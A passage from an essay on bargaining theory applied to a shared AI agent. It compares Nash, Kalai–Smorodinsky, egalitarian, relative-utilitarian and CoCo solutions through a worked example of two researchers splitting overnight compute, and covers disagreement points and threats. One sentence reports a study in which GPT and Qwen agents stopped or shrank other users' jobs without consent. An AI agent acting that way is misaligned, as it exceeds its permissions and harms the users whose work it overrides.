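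If the laboratory later lifts the cap, the feasible set grows and Tom's utility falls from 0.677 to 0.618. Individual monotonicity allows this because Mira's largest possible gain has risen. So the rule protects Tom from some improvements in the options but not all. He gains from restrictions on Mira, and she has a motive to invent uses for the last hours of the night. An AI that relies on the ideal point has to settle such disputes about extreme options that it will never carry out.

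The equal-area rule is less well known and depends on all the options, not just each person's best one. It picks the frontier point at which the part of the feasible set that is better for Mira has the same area as the part that is better for Tom. It gives her 0.645 of the night without the cap and 0.591 with it, so she loses less from the cap than under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Kıbrıs lists it among rules that economists have defined only for two parties.

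### Three principals

With three principals, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can leave everyone with nothing. In Roth's example, adapted to the laboratory, the agent has time for either Mira's experiment or Tom's, and both would produce data that Priya, the third researcher, needs. The utilities for Mira, Tom and Priya are (1, 0, 1) if the agent runs Mira's experiment, (0, 1, 1) if it runs Tom's, and (0, 0, 0) if it does nothing.

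Each of the three could get 1, so the rule picks the best outcome that gives them all the same utility. Running Mira's experiment with probability *p* and Tom's with probability *q* gives utilities of (*p*, *q*, *p* + *q*). These are equal only if *p* and *q* are both zero, so the agent does nothing all night.

The result is less extreme under free disposal, the assumption that the AI can always give a principal less utility without affecting the others, for example by withholding data from Priya. The AI could then toss a coin to choose the experiment and send Priya the results only half the time, which gives everyone an expected utility of ½. This still deprives her of half the data without benefiting anyone.

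Roth proved that, for three or more principals, no rule can satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry and restricted monotonicity together. The three-person case follows from comparing the example with a larger set in which nobody can get more than 1 and the three utilities can total at most 2. This set is symmetric, so Pareto optimality and symmetry give each person ⅔. It contains the original set and has the same ideal point. Restricted monotonicity therefore limits Priya to at most ⅔ in the original problem, but every Pareto-optimal outcome there gives her 1. Allowing free disposal doesn't remove the contradiction, because the larger set also contains every outcome that disposal adds.

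The usual repair is a lexicographic rule, under which the AI first makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. In the example, the AI tosses the coin and always sends Priya the data, which gives utilities of (½, ½, 1). Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, showed that this is the only efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule that satisfies weakened versions of the two disputed axioms. In these versions, independence of irrelevant alternatives applies only if the ideal point stays the same, and individual monotonicity applies only to comparable problems.

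When the options expand from Roth's original set to the larger one, the repaired rule cuts Priya's utility from 1 to ⅔. The Nash solution chooses the same point as the repaired rule in each set. Tom's original complaint is therefore a weaker reason to prefer Kalai and Smorodinsky's approach when an AI has many principals, because no efficient and symmetric rule can answer every complaint of that kind.

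### Rules that compare gains between people

A scale-invariant rule cannot use the judgement that an hour helps Tom more than it helps Mira. Economists call such judgements interpersonal comparisons of utility. If an AI can measure the principals' utilities on a common scale, it can use the egalitarian solution, which is the best point at which all principals gain the same amount of utility.

For Mira and Tom this is again *x* = 0.618, because both scales run from 0 to 1. Doubling Tom's utilities leaves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution unchanged, but the egalitarian solution raises Mira's share to 0.83, because Tom now needs fewer hours to match her gain. Under the unweighted sum, the same doubling gave Tom the whole night. An error in the common scale can therefore help or hurt the same person, depending on the rule.

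The egalitarian solution relies on a common scale, but it meets a much stronger condition called strong monotonicity, which means that nobody loses when the feasible set grows, whatever happens to the ideal point. Kıbrıs gives a short proof, based on Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), that it is the only symmetric rule that meets this condition, ignores shifts in the zero of each scale, and never picks a point that everyone could improve on. If the AI could reach only the square with one corner at the disagreement point and the opposite corner at (0.618, 0.618), symmetry would make the rule pick that far corner. The real set contains the square, so neither person can get less than 0.618. The point (0.618, 0.618) is also on the real set's frontier, so neither can get more unless the other gets less.

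The egalitarian solution also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Capping Mira at 0.8 doesn't affect it, because removing options can't create a larger equal gain. Nash kept independence, while Kalai and Smorodinsky kept monotonicity. They couldn't keep both because their rules are symmetric and make no interpersonal comparisons. Giving up symmetry would also have allowed both. A rule that gives Mira as much as possible and leaves Tom at his disagreement utility satisfies scale invariance, independence and strong monotonicity, so a rule can satisfy many axioms and still be unfair.

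The egalitarian solution can waste resources even with two principals. Suppose Mira can use only 30% of the night, so her gain can't exceed 0.3. Tom reaches 0.3 with 9% of the night, and the agent is idle for the remaining 61%. A lexicographic version would avoid this waste by giving Tom the remaining time, but he would lose some of it if Mira later found a use for more time. The lexicographic version therefore violates strong monotonicity.

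Proportional solutions fix some other ratio between the gains. If Tom must gain twice as much utility as Mira, for example, she gets 39% of the night. The ratio could correct for a difference between their utility scales or express a judgement that Tom deserves more. The calculation is the same either way, so an AI that uses such a ratio should record which reason applies.

### Adding normalised utilities

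The economist Shiran Rachmilevitch treats the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as a normalised version of the egalitarian one. It rescales each person's utility to run from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at the ideal point, then equalises the rescaled utilities. Relative utilitarianism maximises their sum instead. It is scale-invariant, so it requires no evidence about how much the night matters to Mira compared with Tom. It adopts the convention that everyone's full range counts equally, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution adopts a similar one by equalising fractions of those ranges.

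Peitler and Schlag recommend a version of relative utilitarianism for bargaining that considers only the currently available options that leave nobody worse off than disagreement. It again gives Mira 0.75 of the night. They argue against the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions with a case where only one indivisible experiment can run, Mira's or Tom's. Both solutions choose a fair coin toss over running either experiment for certain. But if an AI ranks options by expected utility, a coin toss between two options can never be better than both of them.

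Relative utilitarianism avoids the inconsistency by treating Mira's experiment, Tom's experiment and every lottery between them as equally good. It therefore permits an AI to run Mira's experiment every time. Peitler and Schlag acknowledge that the conflict affects any rule that requires symmetry before the coin lands. Someone who thinks Tom is entitled to a chance can reasonably conclude that the expected utility axioms are too strong to impose on an arbitrator.

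Another argument for adding utilities concerns timing. Marcus Pivato's *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* cites Roger Myerson's 1981 theorem that the classic utilitarian rule is the only one with a certain "time independence" when the parties face a lottery over future bargaining problems. But the classic rule needs comparable utilities. Normalising removes that need, but the menu version's weights then change from one problem to the next.

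Capping Mira at 0.8 shows how much the weights can matter. The cap lowers the value of her best case, so rescaling makes each of her hours count for 25% more. The sum of the rescaled utilities would be largest at *x* = 0.84, which the cap forbids, so the AI gives her the full 0.8. Tom loses a twentieth of the night, although the cap was meant to protect him. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the same cap lowered Mira's share. Relative utilitarianism also violates individual monotonicity, because in the software example it moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0.7), just as the Nash solution does.

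Peitler and Schlag's other version, which normalises over everything possible in the setting, leaves Mira at 0.75 when the cap is introduced. They illustrate it with a monopolist that sells to students and adults. If the monopolist may charge the groups different prices, students pay $20 and adults $35. Otherwise everyone pays $30. Under the single price, the students' surplus (what the product is worth to them minus what they pay) falls from $10,000 to $2,500, and the adults' rises from $61,250 to $80,000, so the total in dollars is higher. But this version scales each group's surplus so that 1 is what the group would have at a price of zero. On that scale, the students fall from 0.25 to about 0.06, while the adults rise from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are the same size, relative utilitarianism therefore favours separate prices.

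The adults could pay the students enough to make a single price better for both groups, and the two measures would then agree. Without such payments, the dollar total favours the adults because they have more money at stake, while the normalised total favours whoever loses the larger part of their possible surplus. The normalised total would also favour the single price if students made up less than about 29% of the buyers.

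### The mutual worth rule

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described a rule intended to take account of power in the forum post *Gains from trade* (2013). Each party's utility is scaled to 0 at the default outcome and 1 if that party has complete control over the other's decisions, and the AI maximises the sum. Armstrong says that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses the same best case for each party. That is true of a 1978 variant mentioned by Kıbrıs, which calculates the ideal point without requiring that the others get at least their disagreement utilities. The standard version has this requirement, so its ideal point can be lower.

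In the post's example, a republic that spans a galaxy bargains with a slug that may own one leaf. The republic could gain at most a leaf by controlling the slug, and scaling that gain up to 1 multiplies all the republic's utilities by an enormous factor. The slug could gain a galaxy, and scaling that down to 1 makes its other preferences almost irrelevant. Armstrong intended this result, because a powerful party wouldn't accept a rule that spent much of its wealth on a weak one.

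Small differences in power can have the same effect. One commenter imagined that Alice owns slightly more than Carol and that both value resources linearly. If Alice has 101 units and Carol has 100, Alice could gain 100 units from Carol and Carol could gain 101 from Alice, so the sum weights each unit by 1/100 for Alice and 1/101 for Carol. The sum is largest when Alice gets everything, including what Carol already owned. Another commenter added that Alice would have to refuse a gift to both of them if it made Carol slightly richer than her.

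Armstrong replied that any rule that maximises a sum tends to select one end of a straight frontier, and defended the possible losses with an argument from ignorance. The argument assumes that a party is equally likely to face a bargain or its mirror image. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the party the same normalised utility *h* in both cases. The mutual worth rule gives it *y* in one and *z* in the other, and the average of *y* and *z* is at least *h* because the rule selects the largest available sum. The inequality is correct, but a party that knows roughly whom it will face has no reason to treat the two cases as equally likely. A commenter gave the example of Alice, who will lose everything if she meets someone slightly richer and gain very little if she meets someone with almost nothing. Armstrong agreed that she would then prefer the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The principals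 of a shared AI normally know who the others are, so the argument gives them little reason to accept the risk.

Armstrong also offers a version restricted to outcomes in which nobody loses. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) studies cooperation between distant agents who cannot communicate, and makes a similar point about variance normalisation. This method gives every utility function the same variance before adding them. It can leave an agent worse off than it would be without any compromise, so Treutlein prefers a bargaining solution and considers Nash's a natural candidate.

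Mira and Tom can't fall below their disagreement utilities, and control over the whole night is worth 1 to each of them. The mutual worth rule therefore gives Mira 0.75, the same as relative utilitarianism. In the table, "independence" means independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the last column shows Mira's share if she can have at most 0.8.

| Rule | Satisfies | Violates | Information needed besides individual preferences | Mira's share | With the cap |
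|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Pareto optimality, scale invariance, independence | Individual monotonicity | Disagreement point | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Scale invariance, individual monotonicity; Pareto optimality for two principals | Independence; Pareto optimality for three or more | Disagreement and ideal points | 0.618 | 0.542 |
| Lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky | Pareto optimality, scale invariance | Independence if the ideal point moves; full monotonicity for three or more | Disagreement and ideal points | 0.618 | 0.542 |
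| Equal area | Pareto optimality, scale invariance | Independence, individual monotonicity | Disagreement point | 0.645 | 0.591 |
| Egalitarian | Independence, strong monotonicity | Scale invariance; sometimes Pareto optimality | Disagreement point, common utility scale | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Proportional, with twice the gain for Tom | Independence, strong monotonicity | Scale invariance, symmetry; sometimes Pareto optimality | Disagreement point, ratio of gains | 0.390 | 0.390 |
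| Unweighted sum | Pareto optimality, independence | Scale invariance, individual monotonicity | Common utility scale | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Relative utilitarian, current menu | Pareto optimality, scale invariance | Independence, individual monotonicity | Disagreement and ideal points | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Relative utilitarian, whole setting | Pareto optimality, scale invariance, independence within a fixed setting | Individual monotonicity | Everyone's best and worst possible outcomes | 0.750 | 0.750 |
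| Mutual worth | Pareto optimality, scale invariance | Independence, individual monotonicity; can leave someone below disagreement | Default point, value of controlling the other party | 0.750 | 0.800 |

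## Choosing the disagreement point

Until now Mira and Tom have had nothing to fall back on. Suppose Mira owns an old workstation that can do 30% of a night's work for her. It needs the same software licence as the shared agent, so she can use it only if she and Tom fail to agree. Her disagreement utility is then 0.3, and Tom's is still 0.

The Nash solution now maximises (*x* − 0.3)√(1 − *x*). The derivative is zero when 2(1 − *x*) = *x* − 0.3, so Mira's share of the night rises from 0.667 to 0.767. Her share rises from 0.618 to 0.733 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and from 0.618 to 0.775 under the egalitarian one. She gets more under all three solutions even though the agent has the same options as before and the workstation stays off.

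The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions in effect set aside the 30% that Mira could secure alone and divide the other 70% in the same proportions as they originally divided the whole night. Mira's Nash share is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.667, or about 0.767. The proportions stay the same because the remaining problem is a smaller copy of the original and both rules are scale-invariant. In general, if Mira's fallback is worth *d* and Tom's is worth nothing, her Nash share is (2 + *d*)/3, so three extra hours of fallback get her one extra hour of the agent's time. The unweighted sum gives her 0.75 with or without the workstation.

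A bad fallback can outweigh almost any formal advantage. Suppose the AI can run only one experiment, Mira's or Tom's, worth 1 to its owner and 0 to the other person. A contract gives Mira an exponent of 0.99 in the Nash product and Tom 0.01. If they fail to agree, Mira gets −100 and Tom gets 0. A condition derived by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt then implies that the AI runs Tom's experiment for certain. Running Mira's experiment would increase her gain over the fallback by only 1%, from 100 to 101, while Tom gains nothing unless the AI runs his.

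*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes bargaining as optimisation with several objectives and a reference point, and divides a pie between agents with the same utilities as Mira and Tom. An AI can't start optimising until someone supplies the reference point.

### What would happen without an agreement

Critch and Russell imagine people, companies or states considering whether to build or obtain an agent together. If they fail to agree, they might carry on as they are. Using the status quo as the fallback favours whoever is already well served, as Mira is with her workstation. It can also block any change. If the current rota gives Mira 90% of the night and Tom 10%, every other division makes one of them worse off, so no bargaining solution will change it.

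The laboratory might instead withdraw all AI tools until the two agree. This fallback favours the principal who copes best without AI, such as a firm with a large staff. Mira and Tom would both get 0, as in the original case.

Mira and Tom might also scramble for the agent, with the winner taking the whole night. Suppose Mira wins with probability 0.4 and Tom with probability 0.2, and otherwise they crash the system. The Nash solution then gives Mira a share of 0.731. If their chances were swapped, her share would be 0.556. Using the scramble as the fallback favours the likely winner, who starts from a higher disagreement utility. John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, worries about a much larger race, in which everyone hurries to build artificial general intelligence aligned with their own values and destroys a great deal of value in the process.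 Such a race leaves plenty to gain from an agreement, but if both sides are sure they would win, there may be no agreement that both prefer to racing.

Finally, the disagreement point might be that each principal uses a separate AI. This favours people who can afford a good one, and people who get most of what they want from a small amount of work. How much everyone loses by failing to agree depends on how well the separate AIs cooperate.

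### How separate agents perform

The overnight budget was one of four settings in which Paliskara and colleagues compared a single coordinator with one agent per user. In the others, programmers' agents shared a queue for merging code before a release, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The experimenters ran most of the 77 scenarios 20 times for each arrangement. The coordinator read every user's request, while each agent in a team initially saw only its own user's. They tested teams with and without a way to send messages.

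The coordinator did better than the messaging teams in every setting. In the overnight setting, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 reached 32% of the best attainable result as a coordinator and 12% as a team. Without messages, the teams fell to 7% with Claude Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. The gap was smaller in the merge queue, where Opus 5 teams got 81% of the best value and the coordinator got 92%. Personal assistants working in teams honoured a user's special request, such as ordering only a side dish, about half as often as the coordinator did.

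At the clinic, success meant booking the urgent patient in time and rebooking the patient who lost their slot. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 57% of the time and the coordinator 93%. When one call contained all the facts, the teams succeeded 93% of the time and the coordinator 97%.

Many agents did nothing, which was part of the problem. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted in the overnight setting fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Among the personal assistants, messages often arrived too late. In at least 94% of completed runs, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in view when ordering in only 47–67% of them.

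Some of these losses were easy to repair. In the overnight setting, Claude teams of four and eight scored higher than the coordinator when they had a leader that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank everyone's jobs by value. At the clinic, extra instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. If Mira and Tom could adopt such measures after failing to agree, their real fallback is better than what unassisted teams achieved.

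The experiment mostly measured results for the group, but a bargaining solution needs each principal's fallback. The fallbacks may be unequal if some agents are pushier than others. In the overnight setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

Suppose that under this fallback Mira and Tom each have an agent for half the night, and each agent wastes half of that time. The Opus 5 teams had a similar loss, achieving about half as much as the coordinator in the overnight setting. Mira's fallback is then 0.25 and Tom's is √0.25 = 0.5, and the Nash solution gives her only 0.519 of the night. Tom's diminishing returns reduced his share when both had nothing to fall back on, but now they help him, because a quarter of a night's work already gets him half of what he wants. If the separate agents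 wasted nothing, the fallback would be an even division, and the two would have nothing to gain from sharing.

With three or more principals, some can still cooperate if a general agreement fails. Suppose Mira and Tom each produce data that Priya can use when they work separately, but would prefer a joint project that is useless to her. Priya does well if everyone works alone, but Mira and Tom can cooperate without her. Treutlein shows that in such cases it may be impossible to give everyone at least what they would get if everyone worked alone without some subgroup preferring to leave the agreement. He considers this a strong argument against using the outcome where everyone works alone as the disagreement point.

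### When no fact settles the fallback

All the fallbacks so far are predictions that evidence could support or refute. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, however, imagine a bargain among the moral theories a person finds plausible. Theories can't leave a negotiation, and no fact determines what would happen if they did. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore propose stipulating a disagreement point and judging it by whether the resulting choices are sensible. An AI that already serves millions of users, none of whom can stop it, is in a similar position.

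One of their candidates is the random dictator point, where each theory gets its favourite option with a probability equal to the person's credence in it. For two people with equal claims, a fair coin decides who gets the whole night, so Mira and Tom both have a fallback of 0.5, and the Nash solution gives Mira 0.631. This fallback protects anyone who would do badly in a real breakdown, but it is undefined when someone has several favourites. Priya needed data that either Mira's or Tom's experiment would produce, so she has no preference between the two, and someone must decide which she would pick as dictator.

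The change from 0.667 to 0.631 is small because the Nash solution already gives each of two principals at least half of their largest possible gain. Nash's proof rescales utilities so that the solution gives each person a gain of 1 and no feasible total exceeds 2. Neither person could then gain more than 2 without pushing the other below the disagreement point. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* calls this guarantee midpoint domination, meaning that each player gets at least the average of their best and worst payoffs.

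*Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) proposes a rule that includes the guarantee. The rule first gives each player an equal fraction of their best payoff (half, for two players), then divides what remains equally. It needs a common utility scale, but errors in that scale affect the outcome less than under the egalitarian solution. Doubling Tom's utilities raises Mira's share from 0.618 to 0.662, compared with 0.83 under the egalitarian solution.

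Another possible disagreement point gives each theory its worst available outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a donor, Abdullah, with four grant applications and two moral theories, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. Cash transfers score 10 on both theories, vegan leaflets 20 and 0, and disease control 15 and 9. The fourth proposal, an experiment that injects rats with random chemicals, scores −50 and 0. Without the rat experiment, the disagreement point is (10, 0), and if the two theories have equal credence, the Nash solution is disease control. Including the experiment lowers the disagreement point to (−50, 0) and changes the solution to cash transfers. The theory that counts all sentient creatures therefore loses influence because of a proposal that neither theory recommends.

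Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by taking the worst outcome only from the Pareto frontier. This limit is especially important for an AI with broad powers. If the AI could delete data that Mira forgot to back up, her worst outcome might be −0.5. Without the limit, her Nash share would then fall from 0.667 to 0.5, even if nobody considered deleting the data.

Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, extends Nash's axioms to rules that select the outcome and the reference point together, so the fallback doesn't have to be chosen separately. He proves that only one rule meets these axioms: the one that maximizes the product of the parties' gains from the reference point to the outcome. For Mira and Tom, the reference point is again a night in which both get nothing. But gains are larger when measured from a terrible option, so the risk to Mira's data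 would move this reference point too.

### Giving each side a share to spend

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a fallback modelled on a market. They treat each moral theory as an agent that owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. Unless the agents make a deal, each spends its share as it likes. If one theory favours deworming children and the other favours local soup kitchens, neither agent has anything to offer the other, so the donor splits the money.

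In another case, more births are better under one theory and worse under the other. If each theory's half of the money went to its preferred programme, the two programmes would cancel out and both theories would end at 0. Spending everything on bed nets against malaria is worth 3 under each theory, so the Nash solution funds the nets. The fallback is therefore also the final outcome unless the theories' programmes interfere with each other or the theories value some third use of the money.

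When the options are indivisible, each theory instead gets a chance of making the whole choice, so the fallback is again the random dictator. In one example, ten giraffes and twenty canaries are trapped in separate flooding shafts. Blocking one shaft scores 10 on both theories, blocking the other scores 20 and 5, and blocking neither scores 16 and 8. An equal-chance lottery between the theories' favourites would be worth 15 and 7.5. Only blocking neither scores higher than this on both theories, so it is the Nash solution. It would also be the solution if the fallback were (0, 0), the worst outcome for both, which shows that the choice of fallback can be unimportant when a good compromise is available.

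Suppose the disagreement point is a lottery that follows each moral theory with probability equal to a person's credence in it. The person has 10% credence in a theory that says to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in one that forbids it. If no compromise is available, the person would push the man one time in ten. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether that is acceptable, and offer a variant that always picks the more probable option.

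Their treatment of indifference is harder to apply to people. Under one theory George must give his savings to charity, while under the other he may buy a car. They allow him to spend the second theory's share on the car. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, because giving that share away would be better under the first theory and no worse under the second. A shared AI that followed the same policy could leave Mira's spare hours idle while Tom had work to do.

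People also have no credences that could set their shares. If Mira and Tom paid equally for the agent, an equal split is a natural starting point, but an AI company's users may have paid nothing. The table shows Mira's share of the night under each fallback.

| If they fail to agree | Fallback (Mira, Tom) | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | (0, 0) | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
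| Status quo, with Mira's workstation | (0.3, 0) | 0.767 | 0.733 | 0.775 |
| Separate agents waste half their time | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.519 | 0.517 | 0.475 |
| They scramble for the agent | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.731 | 0.720 | 0.725 |
| A coin decides who gets the night | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.631 | 0.630 | 0.618 |
| Each uses half the night efficiently | (0.5, 0.707) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Each gets their worst outcome, with Mira's data at risk | (−0.5, 0) | 0.500 | 0.529 | 0.323 |

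In every row but the last, the three rules give shares within 0.05 of one another. Changing the fallback moves the Nash share by as much as 0.27, so Mira and Tom have more reason to argue about the fallback than about the rule.

### One decision at a time or all together

A failure to agree can also apply to one decision or to many. In the earlier example of two yes-or-no decisions, Mira and Tom each got 10 when they bargained over the decisions separately and 19 when they bargained over them together.

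The difference arises because the AI maximises the product of the two people's gains. On the first question, getting her way is worth 19 to Mira, and getting his way is worth 1 to Tom. If the AI decides it in Mira's favour with probability *p*, the product is 19*p* × (1 − *p*). The 19 scales this product equally for every *p*, so the best *p* is ½, and the same is true of the second question. In a joint bargain the AI multiplies the two people's totals, and Mira's total depends on how much more she cares about the first question than about the second. A weighted sum avoids the problem when the decisions are independent, because making the best choice in each then gives the largest total.

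Settling such yes-or-no conflicts by separate coin tosses gives each person, on average, half of what they have at stake. If the AI instead combines the conflicts into one bargain and uses each person's worst result as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives each person at least that much, because it satisfies midpoint domination.

Other decisions have no such guarantee. Suppose Mira and Tom can settle one question with a compromise worth 0.9 to each, where getting their own way would be worth 1. A second question is a yes or no, and getting their way on it is worth 10 to Mira and 1 to Tom. Bargaining over each question separately leads to the compromise and a coin toss, for expected totals of 5.9 for Mira and 1.4 for Tom. A joint bargain gives Mira her way on the second question and Tom his way on the first, for totals of 10 and 1. Tom would rather keep the questions separate, so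 whoever sets the agenda can favour one of them. The AI could protect Tom by using the results of the separate bargains as the fallback for the joint one, but then Mira could gain at most another 0.1.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any grouping of decisions is arbitrary unless it includes all of a person's decisions. This was one of their reasons for tentatively preferring a weighted sum in 2019, although in the published version of their paper, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they no longer find bargaining clearly inferior. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be the plans a person can decide on now. Someone can settle two questions at once but can't choose a complete plan for the rest of their life. For an AI, this boundary would move whenever its ability to plan improved, and it is hard to see why Tom's share should depend on that.

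### Improving a fallback before the talks

A principal who expects to bargain has a reason to improve their fallback first. If buying the workstation lowers Mira's utility by as much as losing 5% of the night would, she should still buy it, because it raises her Nash share by 10 percentage points. Tom's utility falls from 0.577 to 0.483, and the workstation goes unused.

Tom can do the same. If he alone has a workstation that can do 30% of a night's work, Mira's share falls to 0.379. If both have one, her share is 0.511. Each does better by buying a machine, whatever the other does, so both pay for equipment they never use. Companies that expect to negotiate over a joint AI could similarly spend money on rival prototypes just to get better terms.

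An AI could reduce this waste by using the fallbacks people had before anyone knew about the talks. It could also calculate the solution from a stipulated fallback and use the real one only as a minimum. With a stipulated fallback of zero, Mira gets 0.667, which is more than she would get from the workstation, so she has no reason to leave. Buying a machine would help her only if it could do more than two thirds of a night's work.

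The alternating-offers models give this approach some support. If refusing an offer only delays agreement, Mira's option of leaving for 0.3 doesn't improve her terms, because she would do better by staying. But if every refusal risks a final breakdown, she gets 0.3 whenever that happens, so the 0.3 belongs in the disagreement point. In that case, an AI that used the real fallback only as a minimum would give her less than she could expect from bargaining herself.

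Even when Mira's own fallback is fixed, she still has an incentive to manipulate the talks by threatening Tom's fallback, because her share rises when his gets worse.

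## Threats and how they change the outcome

Suppose Mira and Tom can sell a data set they collected together for $100, but only if both sign the contract. Each cares only about the expected amount of money, and neither gets anything without a deal, so they split the price 50–50. Mira then finds an error in one of Tom's old papers. Filing a complaint about it would cost her $10 worth of time and Tom $60 in lost consulting fees. If she can bind herself to file it whenever the talks fail, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−10, −60).

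An agreement now improves on the fallback by $170, which is the $100 price plus the $70 that a complaint would cost the two of them. Each gets half of that gain, $85, so Mira ends up with −10 + 85 = $75 and Tom with −60 + 85 = $25. The threat moves $25 from Tom to Mira even though she never files the complaint.

Her profit is half the difference between the harm to Tom and the cost to her, so a complaint that cost each of them $60 would gain her nothing. If it instead cost Tom $160 and her $10, she would get $125, the whole price plus $25 of Tom's own money.

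### Committing to a fallback

Nash's 1950 paper took the disagreement point as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where the parties choose it. Each party first declares what it will do if the talks fail, and the two declarations together fix the disagreement point. The parties then apply the Nash solution from that point. Since both can foresee this step, each picks the declaration that will lead to the best final bargain for itself, even if acting on it after a real breakdown would be a bad choice.

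This only works if the declarations are binding. Once the talks had failed, Mira could save $10 by dropping the complaint, and if Tom expected her to, he could ignore the threat. At a Nobel seminar recorded in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Harsanyi explained that players in what Nash called cooperative games can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, so that "they can fully commit themselves to specific strategies". A long relationship may make this assumption easier to accept. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) applies Nash's idea to two parties who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, and finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there.

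Threats also work when Mira and Tom divide the night and cannot pay each other. Under the Nash solution, a threat helps Mira if it would destroy a larger fraction of Tom's gain than of hers. Suppose she threatens to delete a software library they both use, which would lower her utility by 0.1 and his by 0.2. Those losses are 15% of her original gain of 0.667 and 35% of his gain of 0.577. The threat raises her share of the night from 0.667 to 0.706.

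### The cooperative–competitive value

When people can pay each other, a short formula gives the result of Nash's two stages. Let *s* be the largest total that Mira and Tom can earn together, and let *m* and *t* be their payoffs if the talks fail. Each gets their fallback plus half of the gain, so Mira's final payoff is

*m* + ½(*s* − *m* − *t*) = ½*s* + ½(*m* − *t*),

and Tom's is ½*s* − ½(*m* − *t*). Only the difference between the two fallback payoffs matters. Mira wants a threat that makes this difference large, and Tom wants one that makes it small, so their choice of threats is a zero-sum contest. John von Neumann's minmax theorem implies that such a contest has a definite value *d*: Mira can guarantee an expected difference of at least *d*, and Tom can prevent her from getting more. The final payoffs are therefore ½*s* + ½*d* for Mira and ½*s* − ½*d* for Tom. In the data-set example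 *s* is 100 and the complaint makes *d* equal to 50, which gives 75 and 25 again.

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, call this pair the cooperative–competitive, or CoCo, value. They derive it by splitting any game into two parts. In the first, both players receive the average of their original payoffs. In the second, one player receives half the difference between the payoffs and the other loses the same amount. Adding the highest shared payoff in the first part to the minmax value of the second gives the formula. They also point out that all the major bargaining solutions coincide once side payments are possible, because each gives both parties the same dollar gain over the fallback. The threats then determine how the total is divided, whether the parties use the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian solution.

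In their example, the threat is ordinary competition. Two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. The more efficient vendor earns $3 per customer and the other earns $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Their combined earnings would be highest, at $680, if the efficient vendor had the beach alone and the other went to the airport. The contest over the difference in their earnings has a value of $200, which is also the difference when both go to the beach. The CoCo value gives each vendor half of the $680, then adds half of the $200 for the efficient vendor and subtracts it for the other, leaving them with $440 and $240. To reach this split, the efficient vendor earns $600 at the beach and pays the other $160 to stay away.

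*Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives an example in which the threat is purely destructive. With payoffs in hundreds of dollars, it could describe a server that Mira controls and Tom uses. If the server is on, Tom can choose a plan that pays Mira $100 and himself $500, or one that pays her $200 and himself $400. If she shuts it down, both get nothing. Whatever Tom chooses, Mira earns more with the server on, so the shutdown threat has no effect in a standard equilibrium analysis, which predicts $100 for her and $500 for him. But shutting the server down would reduce the difference between their payoffs to zero, so the CoCo value is $300 each.

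The outcome also depends on what a threat would cost the person making it. If shutting down the server also cost Mira $100 whenever Tom had chosen his favourite plan, she could no longer bring the difference to zero. The contest would then be worth −$100 to her, and the CoCo value would give her $250 and Tom $350. An older method, which applies Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula to the amount each group can guarantee itself, gives Mira $350 in both versions because it includes the harm she could do to Tom but ignores what that would cost her.

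### When groups threaten one another

Harsanyi extended Nash's idea to any number of players in 1963. Every possible group has a threat power, which is the value of a contest in which its members act together against everyone else and each side tries to maximise its own total payoff minus the other side's. Kohlberg and Neyman show that each person's payoff can be found by averaging the threat powers of all groups of each size that include that person, from the person alone up to everybody, and then averaging the results across sizes. With two people, this reduces to the CoCo value.

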